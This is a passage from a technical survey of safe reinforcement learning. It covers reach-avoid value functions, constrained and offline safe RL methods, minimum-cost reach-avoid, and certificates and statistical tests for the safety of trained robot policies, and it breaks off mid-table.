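All starting states came from the set that the new method had identified as solvable, so each of its failures on the air taxi (7%) was a false success. In a separate test with 1,000 states from inside that set and 1,000 from outside, the predictions were 95.8% accurate, with 84 errors. If the 7% failure rate also held in this test, about 70 of those errors were false successes. Chenevert and colleagues also report that errors in H grow in the second step, so they recommend training H especially well. Their method requires the target, the failure set and the physics to be known in advance.

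*Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) uses a similar discount in continuous time. Its value function is continuous if the discount rate is higher than the rate at which nearby states can move apart under the dynamics.

### Safe after the goal, or on to a second one

Many tasks don't require the agent to stay at the goal. A delivery robot can leave after dropping off a parcel, provided it doesn't crash on the way back. Sharpless and colleagues call this the reach-always-avoid problem. Its value is

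V(s) = min over π of max{ min over t of l(sₜ), max over t of g(sₜ) }.

The second term covers the entire run, including the time after arrival. In the reach-reach problem, the agent must visit two targets in either order, so the margin for the second target replaces g, and the term uses the minimum of that margin over time.

Their main theorem reduces reach-always-avoid to the two problems that researchers could already solve. Let V_safe be the ordinary safety value. The reach-always-avoid value then satisfies the reach-avoid equation with a stricter target margin:

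V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ max{ l(s), V_safe(s) }, min over a of V(s′) } }.

The agent gets credit for reaching the goal only if it can then stay safe forever. The proof splits each run at the point where the agent reaches the goal. After that, only safety matters, and the best value the agent can achieve is V_safe.

Under the ordinary reach-avoid value, the doomed car succeeds because it only has to cross a line 20 m before the wall. The stricter margin makes this a failure, since V_safe is +5, and requires the car to cross the line at no more than √(2·5·20), or about 14 m/s.

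For two targets with margins l₁ and l₂, the new target margin is

min{ max{ l₁, V₂ }, max{ l₂, V₁ } },

where V₁ and V₂ are the values for reaching each target alone. The agent gets credit for a target only if it can still reach the other from there. Sharpless and colleagues illustrate this with a boat that has to supply two islands side by side in a fast river. From upstream it can reach either island, so V₁ and V₂ are both negative, but the current is too strong for it to cross from one to the other. The combined value is correctly positive.

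*Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) extends this approach to an adversary and applies it to drug dosing.

### Why the agent needs a memory

In both problems, the best action can depend on the past. Suppose an agent has one target to its left and the other to its right. A policy that uses only the current state always moves in the same direction from the middle, so an agent that returns from the left target may go straight back to it.

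Sharpless and colleagues add two numbers to the state. For reach-always-avoid, these are the lowest target margin and the highest failure margin so far. They proved that a policy with this information can match the value of the best possible sequence of actions. In their construction, the agent heads for the goal until the next step would worsen the result it has already secured, then follows the safety policy. For two targets, it switches to the policy for the target it has not yet reached. The proofs assume a deterministic environment with finitely many states and actions.

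### Training the parts together

The DOHJ-PPO algorithm changes PPO in three ways. It adds separate policies and value networks for the simpler problems, such as staying safe or reaching one target. It trains these at the same time as the main policy and uses the added value networks' current estimates to compute the stricter target margin. It also starts the added policies' practice runs in states that the main policy has visited, a technique called coupled resets.

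Without the coupled resets, the safety policy may become very good at avoiding danger in places far from the goal but have unreliable values where the main policy uses them. When tested without these resets, the algorithm did no better than standard baselines.

DOHJ-PPO was compared with ten other algorithms on four simulated systems, using 1,000 test runs each. In one task, a fighter jet has to fly through a target plane and then turn before it hits a wall. In another, a half-cheetah has to jump over an obstacle to reach its target without hitting a second obstacle behind it. DOHJ-PPO had the highest or second-highest success rate in all eight tasks, and its lead was largest on the harder systems. Most of the other algorithms often achieved one of the two objectives but rarely both.

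Two approximations weaken the link between these results and the theorem. The first is the discount of Fisac and colleagues, used in the safety part. It is optimistic, so an arrival can have a safe combined value even when a distant failure is already unavoidable. With margins of ±1 and a final γ of 0.999, this can happen when the failure is at least 693 steps away.

The algorithm also averages over random outcomes, which can hide rare failures. Suppose an action leads to the goal with 90% probability, for a value of −1, and into an obstacle with 10% probability, for a value of +1. The average is −0.8, which looks like a success although one run in ten fails. The team proved that when the randomness comes only from the policy, the average is never better than the best policy can achieve, but they have no such guarantee for a random environment.

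In tests with noise added to the half-cheetah's motion, DOHJ-PPO's best success rate on the reach-always-avoid task was 8% to 22% above that of the next-best algorithm, except at the highest noise level, where every algorithm did poorly. On the reach-reach task, its lead was above 30% at most noise levels. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they don't show how reliably training succeeds.

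### Putting off the goal forever

An agent can follow an exact value function and still never reach the goal. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) shows this with an example that has two states, one of which is the goal. At each step, the agent can wait or move to the goal. Without a discount, both actions have the same value, because the goal is still reachable after waiting. An agent that picks any action with the highest value may therefore wait at every step.

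A discount breaks this tie in favor of waiting. In Hsu and colleagues' equation, with margins of ±1, moving now has the value 1 − 2γ, while waiting one step has the higher value 1 − 2γ². The method of So and colleagues solves the problem without a discount. It computes the shortest time in which the agent can still achieve the best value and chooses actions that meet this deadline. If the agent has departed from the plan, the method recomputes the deadline from the agent's actual history.

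The method has been extended to a larger class of tasks written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "avoid A until you reach B" or "keep returning to C". The value of the whole task can also serve as a filter that overrides any action after which the agent could no longer finish the task. In a test with a small Crazyflie drone, an ordinary safety filter prevented a failure but the drone did not finish its task, whereas with the filter for the whole task it avoided failure and finished.

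## Maximising reward or minimising cost inside the safe set

An agent that minimizes the safety value always takes the safest action available, even where a faster one would also be safe. In 2022, Yu and colleagues instead maximized reward as usual and used the safety value as a constraint. They point out that the agent needs the safest action only at the edge of the safe set and can choose actions for their reward further inside.

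Their method, reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, trains a single policy instead of switching between two. Let R_π(s) be the expected return from state s under policy π, and V_π(s) the worst failure margin that π will meet from there. Averaged over starting states, the task is to

maximize R_π(s) if s is in the safe set, and −V_π(s) if it is not, subject to V_π(s) ≤ 0 at every starting state in the safe set.

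From a doomed state, no policy can satisfy the constraint, so the agent ignores reward and makes the worst violation as small as possible. For example, the car travelling at 20 m/s cannot stop in time if it is 35 m from the wall, so it brakes fully. At 60 m, it may hold its speed as long as it starts braking early enough to stop.

A network learns V_π from the equation V_π(s) = max{ g(s), V_π(s′) }, where s′ is the state reached by taking π's action in s. Because the equation has no minimum over actions, it evaluates the policy being trained rather than an optimal one. In practice the team adds Fisac's discount, which makes the values too optimistic.

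### A set that depends on the policy

The objective depends on the safe set, which is unknown before training and which the agent needs a good policy to find. The current policy's feasible set doesn't work as a substitute. A policy that crashes from every state has an empty feasible set, so it satisfies any constraint that applies only within that set. A policy that hasn't yet learned to brake hard has a feasible set that leaves out many safe states, and the agent would stop pursuing reward in them.

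Yu and colleagues avoid drawing the boundary at all. They give each state its own multiplier λ(s), which a network computes, and train on

min over π, max over λ of E[ −R_π(s) + λ(s)V_π(s) ].

Where the policy is safe, V_π is negative, so λ falls toward zero and reward dominates. In a state where the agent cannot avoid a violation, V_π stays positive, so λ climbs to a preset cap and safety dominates. The team proved that the solution approaches that of the original problem as the cap goes to infinity, if both solutions are unique. With a finite cap, λ is again a finite weight, so enough reward can outweigh safety.

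On a point mass with two state variables, the learned set closely matched the one a grid solver computed. A simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5 m, which made perfect tracking impossible. The finished policy had no violations and tracked the circle almost as well as the limits allowed. An agent with a control barrier function was also safe, but it flew only horizontally because the function classed too many states as unsafe. The new method had more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the feasible set.

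### From a yes-or-no set to a probability

Ganai, Gong and colleagues raised two objections a year later in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. First, minimizing the worst violation need not bring the agent back to safety. If a car must stay below 100 km/h and is doing 120, its worst violation is already 20 km/h, so driving at 120 forever scores as well as slowing down. Second, in a random environment, a state is rarely certain to stay safe or certain to lead to a violation.

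Their method, RESPO, therefore learns the probability of ever entering the failure set:

φ_π(s) = 1 if s is in the failure set, and E[φ_π(s′)] otherwise.

Let φ* be this probability under the safest policy, and C_π(s) the discounted sum of all violations from s. The agent maximizes the average of

(1 − φ*(s)) R_π(s) − φ*(s) C_π(s),

and C_π(s) must be zero to the extent that the state is safe. The speeding car now gains by slowing down, because each further second above the limit adds to the sum. For deterministic environments, the team proved that the best policy re-enters its feasible set whenever that is possible, if the discount factor is close enough to one. If every state carries some risk, however, no policy can make C_π exactly zero. The constraint then works as a penalty.

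The circularity remains, because the agent can observe only its current policy's failures, whereas φ* describes the safest policy. RESPO deals with this by updating the estimate of φ* more slowly than the policy, so the policy has time to improve first, but faster than the multiplier on C_π. Reward fell when the team made the estimate learn 10 or 100 times faster, because it tracked the current policy's failures and the agent became too cautious. Reward also fell when the estimate learned 10 or 100 times more slowly, because the multiplier could grow very large before the estimate was useful.

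As with the critic in *Recovery RL*, the discount in the learned estimate makes distant failures look less likely than they are.

In a task where a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. On a half-cheetah with a speed limit, RESPO had no violations and the highest reward of the safety methods, though it had violations on some other tasks. A version of RESPO that kept the probability estimate but went back to using the worst violation had much higher costs, which supports the first objection. PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward.

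### Learning from recorded data

Learning from recorded data is another way to avoid this circular dependence. The Bellman equation for the best avoiding policy doesn't involve the policy being trained, so a learner can estimate the safety value separately from recorded transitions. FISOR, a method from 2024, does this and then trains a diffusion model to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to high-reward actions in feasible states and to safer actions in other states.

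The minimum over actions can be unreliable because a network's estimates can be badly wrong for actions missing from the data. The usual remedy is an asymmetric regression that fits V(s) to Q(s, a), the safety value after a recorded action a, and penalizes V(s) more for lying above Q(s, a) than for lying below it. This pulls V(s) toward the lowest Q(s, a) among the recorded actions.

All of these methods need examples of failure. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider data from robots whose supervisors stop each run just before a collision. The last recorded states are free of collisions, but a collision may already be unavoidable from them. Because the data contain no failures, the learned value function classifies every state as safe.

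Their method, PROCO, generates the missing failures. A language model reads a description of the constraint and writes a cost function in code, with instructions to mark states close to unsafe ones as unsafe too. The program is tested on real samples. It must flag every unsafe sample, of which there are up to 100, and the share of safe samples it flags must fall within a set range. If it fails either test, the language model gets the results and tries again. A set of networks then learns the physics from the data and simulates short continuations of recorded states, with some noise in the actions. PROCO keeps the continuations that end in a violation and uses the most pessimistic network's prediction for them to update the safety value. The policy learns only from real transitions.

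The strict cost function shortens the path from a state where failure is unavoidable to the nearest state marked unsafe, so errors in the simulated physics have fewer steps to build up. The team's proof for a perfect model assumes that one of the networks in the set matches the true physics, which they concede is rarely the case. With an imperfect model, the guarantee weakens as the model error and the number of steps grow.

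The team removed all but 100 unsafe samples per task from 17 Safety-Gymnasium datasets, keeping those samples to check the code, and added PROCO to three existing methods. The table shows each method's results without and with PROCO. Rewards are scaled from 0 to 1 over the range in the original data.

| Method | Tasks counted as safe | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2, then 8 | 6.99, then 1.44 | 0.38, then 0.19 |
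| CAPS | 1, then 12 | 4.96, then 0.69 | 0.38, then 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0, then 15 | 10.70, then 0.60 | 0.50, then 0.14 |

The large gain in safety comes with a large loss of reward. FISOR keeps little more than a quarter of its earlier reward, although much of that earlier reward came from behavior the constraint forbids. Policies counted as safe can apparently still take ten unsafe steps per episode, because Xue and colleagues scale costs by ten and accept a value of up to 1. When FISOR had the full set of unsafe data, adding PROCO still lowered the cost but also reduced the reward. PROCO is therefore most useful where failures are too expensive to record.

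### More than one safe way past an obstacle

A robot facing a pillar can pass on the left or on the right. Most policies draw actions from a single bell curve, and if that curve is centered between the two safe directions, the most likely action is to head straight for the pillar. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses a diffusion policy because it can represent both options at once. Its agent learns online, from its own runs, unlike FISOR's.

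The safety value determines the direction in which the denoising steps push an action a:

- toward higher reward, along α∇Q_r(s, a), if V(s) ≤ 0 and Q(s, a) ≤ 0
- toward a smaller worst violation, along −β∇Q(s, a), if V(s) > 0

Here Q_r is the expected return after a, Q is its safety value, and α and β set the strength of each push. To estimate V, the agent takes the lowest Q among one action from its policy and several random variations of it. This limited search can miss the safest action, so for a given Q the estimate may be too high but never too low, which errs on the cautious side. With 32 candidates instead of 8, a simulated quadrotor had no violations in the test but ended farther from its target.

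Q itself can be too high or too low. If its error never exceeds some ε, requiring values of at most −ε instead of zero would stop the agent from treating a doomed state as safe. The team proved this, but had no way to bound ε and used a threshold of zero in the experiments.

They compared methods on two speed-limit tasks with five training runs each. The table gives reward, then the average number of steps above the limit. RAC is a version of Yu and colleagues' method. ALGD is the diffusion method from Cheng's team that uses an augmented Lagrangian and trains against a budget of 25.

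| Method | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| RAC | 75; 14.5 | 5,014; 391.7 |
| RESPO | 37; 8.4 | 2,323; 8.4 |
| ALGD | 49; 6.5 | 2,695; 42.0 |
| Safe Score Matching | 45; 0.5 | 2,754; 0.0 |

Two of RAC's five half-cheetah runs produced policies that broke the limit at almost every step, so including a state-wise constraint in the objective doesn't guarantee a safe policy. The new method's cost peaked in the first 100,000 training steps and then stayed low. It did less well on a quadrotor task whose path keeps approaching the boundary. It predicted that the fewest states were safe on that task, and RESPO's predictions of safety were correct more often.

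### The cheapest safe route

For many robots the goal itself is a requirement, and the quantity to optimize is the energy or wear on the way there. The minimum-cost reach-avoid problem is to

minimize Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) up to the arrival time T, subject to l(s_T) ≤ 0 and g(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every t ≤ T.

The usual approach rewards reaching a goal and subtracts a weighted cost. Ge and Fan (2024) show in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* how this can fail. In their example, an agent starts at A or B with equal probability. From A it can reach one goal at a cost of 10 or another at a cost of 20. From B it can reach a goal at a cost of 30 or give up at no cost. To always reach a goal at the lowest cost, it should choose the lower-cost goal from A and the only goal from B, for an average cost of 20. Suppose the lower-cost goal from A gives a reward of 10 and the other two goals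 give 20. The agent then chooses the lower-cost goal from A only if the weight on cost is above 1, and goes to the goal from B only if the weight is below 2/3, so no single weight produces both choices.

An expected-cost limit of 20 also fails, because the agent earns more reward by always taking the high-cost goal from A and giving up in a third of the runs from B.

The example depends on its uneven rewards. If every goal earned 20 points, any positive weight below 2/3 would give the right policy. But good weights are also hard to find in practice. The team trained PPO with 75 combinations of goal reward, penalty and cost weight, and their own method beat the best trade-offs between cost and success that any combination reached.

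That method, RC-PPO, adds two variables to the state. The first, y, is −1 until the agent enters the failure set and +1 from then on. The second, z, is the remaining cost budget, as in *Sauté RL*, with a starting value of z₀. The new target margin is

l̂(s, y, z) = max{ l(s), K·y, −z },

where K is a positive constant. This is negative or zero only if the agent is at the target, has never failed and has not overspent. The whole problem has become one of reaching a target, with the value V(s, y, z₀) = min over t of l̂. The lowest possible cost from s is the smallest z₀ for which this value is at most zero.

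In the first phase of training, the agent learns one policy for all budgets by starting each run with a random z₀. In the second, the team removes the policy's randomness, retrains the value network to match, and searches for the smallest workable budget by bisection. If the budget lies between 0 and 100 units, the first test is at 50. A positive value there means the agent needs a larger budget, so the next test is at 75. Ten tests narrow the range to about 0.1 units. The agent either repeats this search in every state or uses another network that has learned the results in advance.

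The search relies on the sign of the value near zero, where a network is least reliable. An estimate that is slightly too low gives the agent a budget too small to reach the goal. But the discount in the training equation makes the value too high, as in other reach-avoid learning, so it tends to raise the chosen budget above the true minimum.

RC-PPO reached the goal about as often as the best earlier methods, at up to 57% lower cost. It learned to swing a pendulum back and forth to build up energy instead of forcing it upright, and to fly a simulated quadrotor with the wind at first instead of against it.

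The theory assumes deterministic dynamics, where the policy and starting state determine the total cost. With noise, the same policy can stay within budget in one run and exceed it in the next. When So and colleagues added noise to the pendulum's controls, their method still reached the goal every time, but its cost rose from 35.3 to 132.9 at the higher noise level. The cost of PPO with a small fixed weight on cost rose from 97.7 to 150.2, so most of their method's advantage disappeared. The pendulum task has no failure set, so this test doesn't measure collisions under noise. So and colleagues also note that the value doesn't differ between two policies that both miss the goal, even if only one of them crashes.

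### A certificate for the probability of success

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows for random outcomes by requiring a probability of at least p that the agent reaches the target without failing. The agent minimizes expected cost in states where it can meet this requirement, and maximizes the probability of success elsewhere.

They set the failure margin g to +M in the failure set and −M outside it. The target margin l is −M in the target set and positive outside it. For a given policy, the value satisfies

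V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), γE[V(s′)] } },

where the average covers both the environment's randomness and the policy's. The update is a contraction, so there is exactly one solution. If V(s) is negative, the policy succeeds from s with probability at least −V(s)/M. The team calls such a lower bound a reach-avoid probability certificate.

To prove the bound, let W = −V/M, which is 1 in the target set and −1 or lower in the failure set. In any other state where W is positive, both margins drop out of the equation, leaving W(s) = γE[W(s′)]. If we apply this equation repeatedly, a run that reaches the target after T steps contributes γᵀ, and a run that enters the failure set contributes nothing positive. W(s) is therefore at most the average over all runs, counting γᵀ for each successful run and zero for each failed one. Since γᵀ is at most 1, this average is at most the probability of success.

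By the same argument, the bound is loose when the target is many steps away. If a policy is certain to reach the target in exactly 200 steps, W = 0.99²⁰⁰ at γ = 0.99, so the certificate guarantees only a 13% probability of success. It can guarantee 50% only if the target is within 68 steps. At γ = 0.999, which the team used for its method, the guarantee is 82% for 200 steps and 37% for 1,000. A higher γ would tighten the bound further but slow learning.

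Failures also loosen the certificate. The earlier action, which leads to the goal with 90% probability and otherwise into an obstacle, has an average value of −0.8M when γ is close to one, so the certificate gives an 80% probability of reaching the goal instead of 90%.

To undo the discounting, Pan and colleagues divide by a compensation factor, the average of γᵀ over successful runs only:

p̂(s) = −V(s) / (M·φ(s)), where φ(s) = E[γᵀ | success].

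In the 200-step example φ is also 0.134, so the estimate returns to 100%. The team states that p̂ is not a certified bound. By the argument above, dividing by the exact φ would still give a lower bound, because W is at most φ times the probability of success. But the algorithm learns φ with a network from the current policy's successful runs. If the true factor is 0.134 and the network's output is 0.10, a policy that succeeds 70% of the time can get an estimate of 94%. (The original bound also needs an exact V, which a network doesn't provide either.)

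The resulting algorithm, RAPCPO, uses an update that raises the chance of success in every state. In states where p̂ is at least p, the update also lowers cost, and it removes the parts of the two gradients that conflict. Which states these are depends on the policy in training, so the circularity of 2022 remains. The proof shows convergence only to a local optimum of this substitute problem.

The team set p to 0.5 and tested the method on tasks from the RC-PPO paper, with 10% noise in the actions of the hopper and the half-cheetah. The costs in the table are averages over successful runs.

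| Task | RC-PPO, cost | RAPCPO, cost | RAPCPO, share of runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 100.8 | 58.2 | 78% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 54.1 | 35.5 | 89% |
| Hopper, with noise | 63.8 | 42.1 | 94% |
| Half-cheetah, with noise | 66.4 | 40.3 | 80% |

With equal training, RC-PPO succeeded in only 62% of runs with the point robot and 74% with the aircraft. *Sauté RL* came close to RAPCPO's costs, but often by staying somewhere safe without finishing the task.

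The target margin grows with distance from the goal, which gives the agent guidance long before it arrives. With a simpler equation that gives credit only on arrival, success on the noisy hopper fell from 94% to 32%, even with the compensation factor. Leaving out the factor raised costs, because the agent then underestimates its chance of success and uses effort to increase it.

Success rates of 78% to 94% are well above the required 50%, so p is a poor predictor of how often the agent will succeed. On the hopper, values of p from 0.1 to 0.7 all gave high success rates at moderate cost. From 0.8 to 1, cost rose sharply but the success rate hardly improved. At p = 0 the agent barely moved, because it didn't have to reach the goal and staying nearly still minimised cost.

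## Proving and testing that a trained policy is safe

The convergence theorems for safety and reach-avoid values cover only finite tables, exact updates or endless training, so they don't prove that a finished neural network is safe. A certificate can prove this without reference to the training. It is a function whose properties, once checked, guarantee that a policy is safe, regardless of how the function was found. A neural network can therefore produce a candidate certificate for a separate program to check.

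### A function that has to climb before the agent can fail

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for systems with random disturbances, the reach-avoid supermartingale. (A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value.) For a fixed policy and a required success probability p, it is a continuous function W such that

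- W(s) ≥ 0 in every state
- W(s) ≤ 1 in every starting state
- W(s) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in the failure set
- E[W(s′)] ≤ W(s) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0, in every state outside the target set where W(s) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

With p = 0.99, W must rise from at most 1 to at least 100 before the agent can fail, even though it falls on average at every step. By a classical inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at W₀ reaches a level λ with probability at most W₀/λ, so the agent fails with probability at most 1%. W also can't keep losing an average of ε per step forever, because it can't become negative. Within 1/ε steps on average, either the agent reaches the target or W reaches 100. The agent therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 99%.

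Suppose a robot in a corridor starts one place from its target, with a pit four places from the target. Each step takes the robot one place towards the target with probability 90%, and otherwise one place towards the pit. Let W be 0.2 at the target and 1, 5, 25 and 125 at the next four places, so that it is 1 at the start and 125 at the pit. At the start, the expected next value is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.68, and at the other places before the pit W also falls by 32% on average. The robot therefore falls into the pit with probability at most 1/125, or 0.8%. The exact figure is 0.12%, so the bound from a valid certificate can be quite loose.

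Since 1/(1 − p) is undefined at p = 1, this certificate can't prove that the agent avoids a failure set with probability one. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) handle that case by pairing the function with a set of states that the agent never leaves. They also show that an ordinary value function can serve as the certificate. If the agent earns 1 point for each step at its goal, its expected return rises on average as it approaches the goal, so 1/(1 − γ) minus that return falls. Their theorem requires a policy that already succeeds with probability one, and they tested it on a small grid world where they could solve the Bellman equation exactly. A neural network's estimate of the value function would still need to be checked in every state. The probability certificates that Pan and colleagues learn during training also lack this check.

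### Finitely many checks for infinitely many states

Žikelić and colleagues use a loop to find both the policy and its certificate. A learner trains two networks, one for the policy and one for W, to meet the conditions at a list of sampled states. A verifier then searches the whole state space for violations. If it finds any, it adds them to the list and the learner trains again. The loop ends with a proof or stops without an answer at a three-hour time limit.

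The verifier can test only finitely many points, so it covers the states between them with Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change with its input. Let L_f, L_π and L_W be these constants for the dynamics, the policy and W. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, it is enough to check at the grid points that

E[W(s′)] < W(s) − τK, where K = L_W(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

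Moving a distance τ away from a grid point changes W(s) by at most L_W·τ. It also changes the action by at most L_π·τ, the next state by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and W at the next state by at most L_W·L_f(L_π + 1)τ. The two changes in W add up to at most τK, so if W falls by more than τK at the grid point, it still falls at every point within τ. With L_f = 1, L_π = 2 and L_W = 5, K is 20, so on a grid with τ = 0.001, W has to fall by more than 0.02 at each point. For the starting states and the failure set, the verifier passes intervals through the network, layer by layer, to find the range of W in each cell.

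Stricter limits on the failure probability are harder to verify. Proving a limit of one in a million requires W to rise a millionfold, which makes it steep, so the grid must be finer. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by 4 with two state variables and by 64 with six. Refining the grid only where necessary reduces the computation. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) starts with a grid of any resolution and splits only the cells it has not yet classified.

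The 2022 experiments covered three tasks with two state variables each. Žikelić and colleagues certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple linear system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task. They also started the loop from policies with little training. The loop found no certificate when these policies stayed fixed. When it could change them too, it certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but the pendulum policy was too poor to repair.

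Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, made the check part of training. They divide the state space into cells, compute a bound on the worst violation in each cell, and train the network to reduce the total. Once the total reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and no separate verifier is needed. They split only the worst cells and merged others, which let them handle systems with continuous random noise and up to five state variables, compared with two in the closest earlier work.

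### Verified safety values

For systems without noise, a learned safety value can serve as a certificate even if it doesn't satisfy its Bellman equation. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, check only two conditions for a fixed policy:

- if V(s) ≤ 0, then g(s) ≤ 0
- if V(s) ≤ 0, then V(s′) ≤ 0.

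The first condition keeps the set V ≤ 0 clear of the failure set, and the second keeps the agent inside V ≤ 0. A one-step check is enough to rule out distant failures, because any run that starts in the set and eventually fails must leave the set at some step, where the check would find a violation.

A network built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, is linear within each region where the same units are active. The verifier therefore gives each unit a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active and solves the resulting mixed-integer program. The value network has 64 such units, so there are up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, although a solver can rule out most of them in groups. Training also encourages neighbouring states to activate the same units, which reduces the number of regions.

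A network that is positive everywhere passes both conditions but is useless, because its safe set is empty. The team therefore measured what share of the policy's truly safe states the verified set contains. Over nine tasks with two to six state variables, this share ranged from 96% for a pendulum to 40% for a cart with a pole and for a three-jointed robot arm. On the arm, the verifier found another violation 14 times after the search had almost stopped finding them.

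One of the tasks came from *Agile But Safe*. A value network trained by that paper's method, without verification, classed a state as safe, but the robot dog went on to hit an obstacle from that state. The verified network excluded that state and still kept 87% of the safe states. However, the team had simplified the task to five numbers, which gave the robot's speed and the positions of the goal and a single obstacle.

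*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, October 2026) improved the search. It uses decision trees to find whole regions that contain violations and trains on samples from those regions, instead of correcting single violations. On the robot arm, the verified share rose from 49% to 70%, and the average time fell from over two hours to 29 minutes. On the cart with a pole, the verified share did not rise, because the trees' box-shaped regions fit that task's curved boundary badly. The tasks still had at most six state variables, and the value networks in the main tests still had 64 units.

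Errors in a value network do not compromise safety if they all make its predictions more cautious. *ConDR* (2026) notes that an error of one sign in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation only enlarges the predicted unsafe set, whereas existing error bounds enlarge it everywhere by the size of the worst violation. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton--Jacobi--Isaacs Equations* (2026) trains a candidate, then verifies a bound on its error in one direction. Random tests are a poor substitute for this verification. According to *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), a network that satisfies the equation everywhere except at kinks is too optimistic at the kinks, which randomly chosen states almost never hit.

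Some papers use "certify" for something weaker than a proof. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) use recorded data to learn which states allow one more safe step, then two, and so on. They proved that the exact sets shrink to the true safe set. At deployment, however, an action is "certified" if a network's score for it exceeds a threshold, so certification is only a prediction that the action is safe. Their method met the average cost limit on all 17 benchmark tasks, which is good evidence of low cost but doesn't prove that any particular state is safe.

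### Updating a policy without losing the proof

A safety proof for one policy no longer applies once further training changes the network. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead certifies a box of policies around the original one. Each network parameter may move up or down by a set amount, and every policy within these limits is safe on the original task. The agent can then learn a new task with any gradient-based algorithm, as long as it clips the parameters back into the box after each update.

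To compute the box, the team lists every state in which some action could lead to failure at the next step. If m actions are safe in such a state, the policy must give them a combined probability above m/(m + 1). With three safe actions, that is more than 75%, so the most likely safe action has a probability above 25% and every unsafe action is below 25%. An agent that always takes its most likely action therefore takes a safe one. The team uses interval bounds on the network's outputs to prove this for the whole box at once, and an optimizer makes the box as large as it can.

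The method needs a finite list of states and at least one safe action in each. Because the list covers only the next step, a designer would also have to label actions as unsafe if they lead to states from which the agent cannot avoid entering a forbidden region.

In a grid world with holes in the ice, agents learned one layout and then a second. After ordinary retraining, only 10% still avoided the holes in the first layout, and none reached its goal. A common method that penalizes changes to important parameters raised the share that avoided the holes to 60%, and SafeAdapt kept it at 100%. Agents trained with any of the three methods learned the second layout perfectly, although on larger grids those trained with SafeAdapt did slightly worse on it. The guarantee covers only the first layout, so the agent can still fall into the new holes while it learns. The box may also contain no policy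 that can do the new task.

### What a clean test record proves

If a policy fails in a fraction δ of runs, the probability that n independent runs are all clean, meaning free of failures, is (1 − δ)ⁿ. After n clean runs, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any δ that makes this probability less than 5%, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. After a thousand clean runs, the bound is about 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean runs, or nearly six years of non-stop testing if each run lasts a minute. If one of those three million runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in a million.

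This calculation assumes that the test runs resemble those in actual use and that the policy stays the same. If the team retrains the policy after a failure, the count restarts from zero. Testing many candidates and keeping one with a clean record also invalidates the calculation. Of 20 policies that each fail in 0.3% of runs, about one will complete 1,000 runs without a failure by luck.

By this measure, the certified probabilities of 2022 look modest, since 44 runs without a failure are enough to support a success rate of 93.3%, and 30 are enough for 90.4%. But the certificate holds from the worst starting state and without a time limit, whereas a test estimates the average over starting states for runs of the length tested.

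Sampling can also replace the grid in the search for a certificate. In their second method, Kong and colleagues fit the last layer of the network to the certificate's conditions at randomly drawn states, which is a linear program. By the standard result for this scenario approach,

(2/ε) · (d + ln(1/β))

samples are enough to ensure, with confidence 1 − β, that the conditions hold except in a share ε of the state space, where d is the number of adjustable weights. With 64 weights, ε = 0.1% and β at one in a million, that is about 156,000 samples. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, and the team reached at least ten.

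The exception is more serious than its size suggests. A doorway may take up 0.1% of a map, but if every run passes through it, a violation there can affect every run. Kong and colleagues point out that the certificate is valid if the conditions also hold in the remaining region, but the method doesn't guarantee that they do.

Conformal methods use samples to correct the threshold of a learned value. Suppose testers collect 99 states from which the policy failed, and the network's lowest value for them is −0.3. The testers then lower the threshold from 0 to −0.3 and accept only states with values below it. If the next failing state comes from the same source, its value is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the probability that it would be accepted is at most 1%. The lower threshold also rejects every good state with a value between −0.3 and 0.

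*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) chooses a threshold with a statistical guarantee for a learned reach-avoid set. With confidence 1 − β, a randomly drawn state below the threshold belongs to the true set with probability at least 1 − ε. The simulated runs contain no disturbances, so the method also needs a known limit on how far disturbances can push the vehicle off its path. Because the guarantee applies to randomly drawn states, a planner that searches for the best state the threshold allows may pick wrongly accepted states with probability greater than ε.

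### The model in the proof and the system in use

The guarantees differ in which states they cover and in what they assume about the system.

| Method | States covered | System covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
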